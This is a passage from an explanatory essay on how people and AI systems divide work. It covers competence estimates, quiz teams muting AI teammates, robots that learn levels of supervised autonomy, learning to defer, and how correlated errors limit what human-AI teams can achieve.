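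Handing over work may also lower that figure. Koch cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 994 students practised with tutors based on GPT-4. Students with the basic version did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse once they had to work without it. A version that made students set out their reasoning before it revealed answers largely avoided the loss. Someone who has handed over a task for a year may therefore be less skilled at it than they remember.

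People may also hold an agent to a stricter standard than themselves. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) suggest that someone who sees an AI make mistakes may rightly think less of it without realising that they would have done no better. Steyvers and Kumar also note that people do better when they make many decisions and see the results. In an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, people took account of their own confidence, the AI's confidence and its overall accuracy, and their reliance on the AI was close to the best possible.

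### Estimating both chances for each case

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) used a program to estimate the person's and the AI's chances of correctly judging whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year from five attributes, such as age and occupation. The AI's confidence matched its accuracy well, so the program could use it as $p_A$. The team had found in a small study that people's stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, so the program couldn't use it to estimate their chance of success.

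To estimate $p_H$, the program needed to know how each participant made decisions. Participants first judged 20 cases alone. The program fitted a decision tree to their answers, turned it into if-then rules and let them correct the rules. For each new case, it then found the 10 most similar past cases and used the rules to predict what the participant would have answered:

$$p_H \approx \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left[w_i z_i + (1-w_i)\cdot 0.5\right], \qquad w_i = \frac{2}{2+d_i}.$$

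Here $z_i$ is 1 if the predicted answer to past case $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $d_i$ is the distance between that case and the new one. A right answer counts as 1 at a distance of 0, as 0.75 at a distance of 2, and as little more than a guess when the cases are very different.

In a test with 30 people, the corrected rules predicted 81% of their next answers. People's estimated and actual accuracy correlated at 0.48, so the estimates captured about a quarter of the variance in accuracy between people. When only the person or only the AI was right, the program picked the right one 76% of the time, compared with 67% for trusting the AI whenever its confidence was above 70%.

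The main experiment had 293 participants and compared three ways of using the estimates. One interface displayed the person's and the AI's chances of being right side by side. Another asked for the person's answer first if the person was more likely to be right, and otherwise showed the AI's answer straight away. The third showed only an explanation, without the AI's answer, if the person was more likely to be right. Ma and colleagues report that all three improved team performance and led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong.

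This is good evidence that $p_H$ is worth estimating, but not that participants learned either competence model, since two of the interfaces never showed them the estimates. The method also requires past cases with known answers and people whose decisions fit a few simple rules, which would be hard to arrange for most of the work people give to a language model.

### When quiz teams let an AI answer

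In all these experiments, people saw the AI's advice on a case before their final decision, unless the interface hid it. Delegation is harder because the person has to decide before seeing the answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of decision in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Over 24 games, it recorded 387 decisions about delegation and 1,440 about whether to use an AI's suggestion.

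Before each round, every team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that are now well behind the leading ones. Players knew the AIs only by nicknames and had to learn their abilities by watching them play. In the part of the game that tested delegation, a moderator read out gradually easier clues, and any person or AI could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one usually lost 5 and barred the whole team from that question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, but an AI they left unmuted could answer for them without review.

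The AIs' recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether teams muted them. Teams also muted them up to 30% more on topics the AIs handled badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history. So teams had some idea of which topics the AIs were good at, and used it alongside a general impression.

Whether to mute an AI also depends on how well the players would answer in its place. The AIs were right about 71% of the time, which earns roughly 5.6 points per answer, while the players were right 80% of the time and earned about 7. An AI loses points on average only if it is right less than a third of the time. Above that, muting it helps only if a teammate would have earned more.

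Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on all the time. Gor and colleagues estimate that these teams got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, so better choices could have added at most about 27% to that gain. The estimate is rough because nobody knows whether a player would have answered correctly if an AI had not interrupted first.

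Only 9% of the decisions to mute the AI came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early decisions came almost 10 of the 20 questions too soon on average. Gor and colleagues treat late muting as overreliance, but a team that knows nothing about an AI has to see some mistakes before it has reason to mute it. The early decisions are more clearly errors, apparently made after a few bad answers. The paper also states that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, which can't be right if nearly three quarters of the decisions were late.

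In the other part of the game, teams agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

| Whose answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| The team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer every time | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than someone who could choose perfectly between the two AIs, partly because the question writers aimed for questions on which people and AIs would have different weaknesses. Ordinary work may offer people and AIs fewer chances to make up for each other's weaknesses.

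One of the researchers watched recordings of the games to find out why teams revised their answers. Agreement between AIs accounted for 55% of these decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35%, and an AI's reputation for 2%. Agreement could also mislead teams, who failed to adopt a correct answer 64.5% of the time when one AI gave the same wrong answer as they did. Agreement is good evidence only if the two parties wouldn't have made the same mistake anyway.

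### Robots that learn how much autonomy they may use

Muting is all or nothing, but a person can also let an agent act only with permission or only under supervision. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe robots that learn from a supervisor's reactions which of these arrangements to use in which situation. Their main example has four levels:

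| Level | Who acts | Feedback the robot can receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | A person | None |
| 1: verified | The robot, after asking permission | Approval or refusal |
| 2: supervised | The robot, while a person watches | An override, or no reaction |
| 3: unsupervised | The robot | None |

The robot's autonomy profile lists the levels of autonomy it may use for each action in each situation. The robot also estimates how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override. When it plans a task, it chooses actions and levels together to keep the total burden low, including the demand on the person's time.

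The following times are invented. Opening a door for the robot takes the person 5 minutes. Answering a request takes 2 minutes, plus 5 if the person refuses and opens the door. Watching the robot takes 1 minute, plus 8 if the person has to step in.

| How often the person lets the robot act | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| 50% | 5 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
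| 90% | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

In the first row, the robot should leave the door to the person. In the second it should ask permission, and in the third it should act under supervision. The robot updates its estimates after each reaction from the person. It also occasionally tries the next level up or down, and does so more often if that level looks efficient. If its profile doesn't include that level, it has to ask the person first, and it adds the level if the person agrees. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration.

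They recommend a strict starting profile where failure would be serious. One of their examples is a self-driving car that has to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. At first it must ask permission to pull out, or leave the driving to the person. Once the car is in the oncoming lane, stopping to wait for an answer is no longer safe, so it may continue only if the person is driving or ready to take over.

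Basich and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually use the most efficient suitable level of autonomy everywhere if every situation keeps coming up, the person's reactions settle into a stable pattern, and the person is willing to allow each level on the way. In a simulation of a delivery robot on a campus, the robot asked permission for 46% of its actions in the first run. By run 150, it did 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to the person. It needed about 275 reactions to get there on a single route and about 375 when the routes varied. The person's reactions were also simulated, and real supervisors are likely to be less consistent.

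Basich and colleagues define competence as the optimal level of autonomy given how the person really reacts, so it depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. A supervisor who trusts the robot too little will keep it at a low level, while one who trusts it too much may let it act alone (level 3) where it fails. The second mistake is harder to correct because the robot gets no feedback at level 3.

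The robot may also lack the features it needs to make sense of its supervisor's reactions. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but can't pull them open, and can't tell push doors from pull doors. The supervisor's sensible approvals and refusals look random to it, so it may have to keep asking at every door.

### Letting an algorithm assign the cases

In learning to defer, neither the person nor the agent has to negotiate who does what. An algorithm assigns each case before anyone works on it. It trains two functions together on past cases: a classifier $h$, and a deferral rule $d$ that equals 1 if a case goes to the person and 0 if it goes to the classifier. The aim is to minimise the number of wrong final answers,

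$$\sum_i \left[(1-d(x_i))\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i] + d(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i^H \neq y_i]\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer to case $i$ and $y_i^H$ is the person's. The deferral rule is a competence model of both parties, because it has to learn which of them is more likely to be right on each kind of case.

Training the two together can produce a classifier that is worse alone but better in a team. Suppose a developer can build either the example agent or one that is right on 85% of both types. The second agent is more accurate alone, at 85% versus 80%. But the example agent and the person together reach 86.7% if the agent does type A and the person does type B. The person can't improve on the second agent for either type. Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case efficiently.

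A deferral rule learns from correct answers rather than from what a supervisor permits, as a competence-aware robot does, so it is less likely to pick up a supervisor's misplaced trust. It also saves the person from judging the agent. But it needs a record of the person's unaided answers, and it becomes inaccurate as the person's skill changes. Someone who receives only the cases that the agent does badly also gets no practice on the others, and may be unable to take over if the agent fails.

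### Why teams seldom beat their better member

The quiz teams beat both their own first answers and their AIs, but most studies don't find this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 studies and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' $g = -0.23$). According to Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, the combination beat the better of the two in only 30% of cases. This benchmark is slightly too strict when the person and the AI are about equally good, because the higher of two noisy averages tends to be too high.

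Combinations of people and AI tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content. They also tended to gain where people alone did better than the AI, and to lose where the AI did better. The studies go up to mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about current language models.

When an AI is much more accurate than a person, the person will find it hard to improve on accepting all its answers. On type A cases, where the example agent is right 95% of the time and the person 70%, the agent is right in 89% of their disagreements if their errors are independent. The person would have to pick the right answer in more than 89% of these disagreements to do better than accepting everything. Across both types, the agent is right in 63% of disagreements. Someone who sides with the agent on type A and with themselves on type B picks the right answer in 81%, which accounts for the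 gain over accepting everything.

A team can also fail because its members make the same mistakes. If $e_H$ and $e_A$ are their error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

$$e_H e_A + \rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_A(1-e_A)}.$$

A person who can only choose between the two answers can't get these cases right. For a person and an agent who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the correlation makes a large difference:

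| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 88% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

In the last row, knowing exactly where the agent fails would not help the person, because they fail in the same places. The middle row leaves half as much room for improvement as the first. In the review-judging study by Bansal and colleagues, the AI's errors overlapped most with people's on book reviews, where its help improved accuracy relatively little.

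Guo and colleagues go further and claim that above a certain correlation, no method of combining answers by confidence can beat the better member. Their formula for the threshold doesn't support the examples they give. For two parties with the same accuracy $a$, it reduces to $a^2/(1-a)$, which is 0.5 when both are guessing but 2.25 when both are 75% accurate. A correlation can't exceed 1, so two parties with 75% accuracy can never reach the threshold. Yet the paper uses two radiologists with 75% accuracy and a correlation of 0.8 as an example of a pair that probably can't improve. By the formula for shared errors, they would disagree on 7.5% of cases, and picking the right answer in 70% of those would raise accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

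Guo and colleagues argue that neither party would be confident in those cases, so there would be no basis for choosing between their answers. Confidence may often be no help there, but a competence model can add other information, such as that one of the radiologists is better at reading a particular kind of scan. In their analysis of 4,000 pairs of people and AI models on an image task with 16 categories, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average from combining their answers, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which was not significant. These results support the general point that shared errors limit a team, but they fit a gradual limit and do not support an exact cutoff.

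Steyvers and Kumar propose a way to tell whether a team fails because its members make the same mistakes or because the person relies on the AI badly. Researchers can collect the person's and the AI's answers separately, combine them statistically and compare the result with the person's final decisions. If the combined answers are better than those of the person or the AI alone but the person's final decisions aren't, a better competence model might help. If no combination does better, the team needs a different agent or a different person.

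Discussion can sometimes get round the limit by producing an answer that nobody had at first. Gor and colleagues report that their quiz teams reached the correct answer in 5.5% of cases where neither the players nor the AIs had started with it.

### When both sides learn

People and agents can also change how they divide the work as they learn about each other, which researchers call co-learning. In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simulated robot that helped people find earthquake victims and bring them to safety. They distinguish learning that happens by itself during the work from planned learning. For planned learning, they designed short exchanges at set points in the task where partners share what they know. For example, a partner that can't do its part might explain what it did, so that its teammate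 notices what it doesn't know.

Participants learned more about the task and understood the robot better than people who had no such exchanges, but their teams didn't perform better. An earlier study by the same group had the same result. Its researchers thought people had treated the robot as a tool and hadn't realised that learning about it would help the team. In the 2025 study, people interacted with the robot more and showed more commitment, but performance didn't improve, so a lack of engagement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Understanding a partner helps only if it leads to a better division of the work, and it didn't clearly do so in the ship-repair study either.

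The 2025 study tested only what people learned. If the robot also learns, each partner's competence model can go out of date as the other changes. Basich and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming that the supervisor's reactions eventually settle, which they expect as long as the robot's underlying abilities stay the same. A robot that keeps improving does not meet that condition. Its supervisor would have to revisit old refusals from time to time, or the robot would keep asking for help with doors it had since learned to open.
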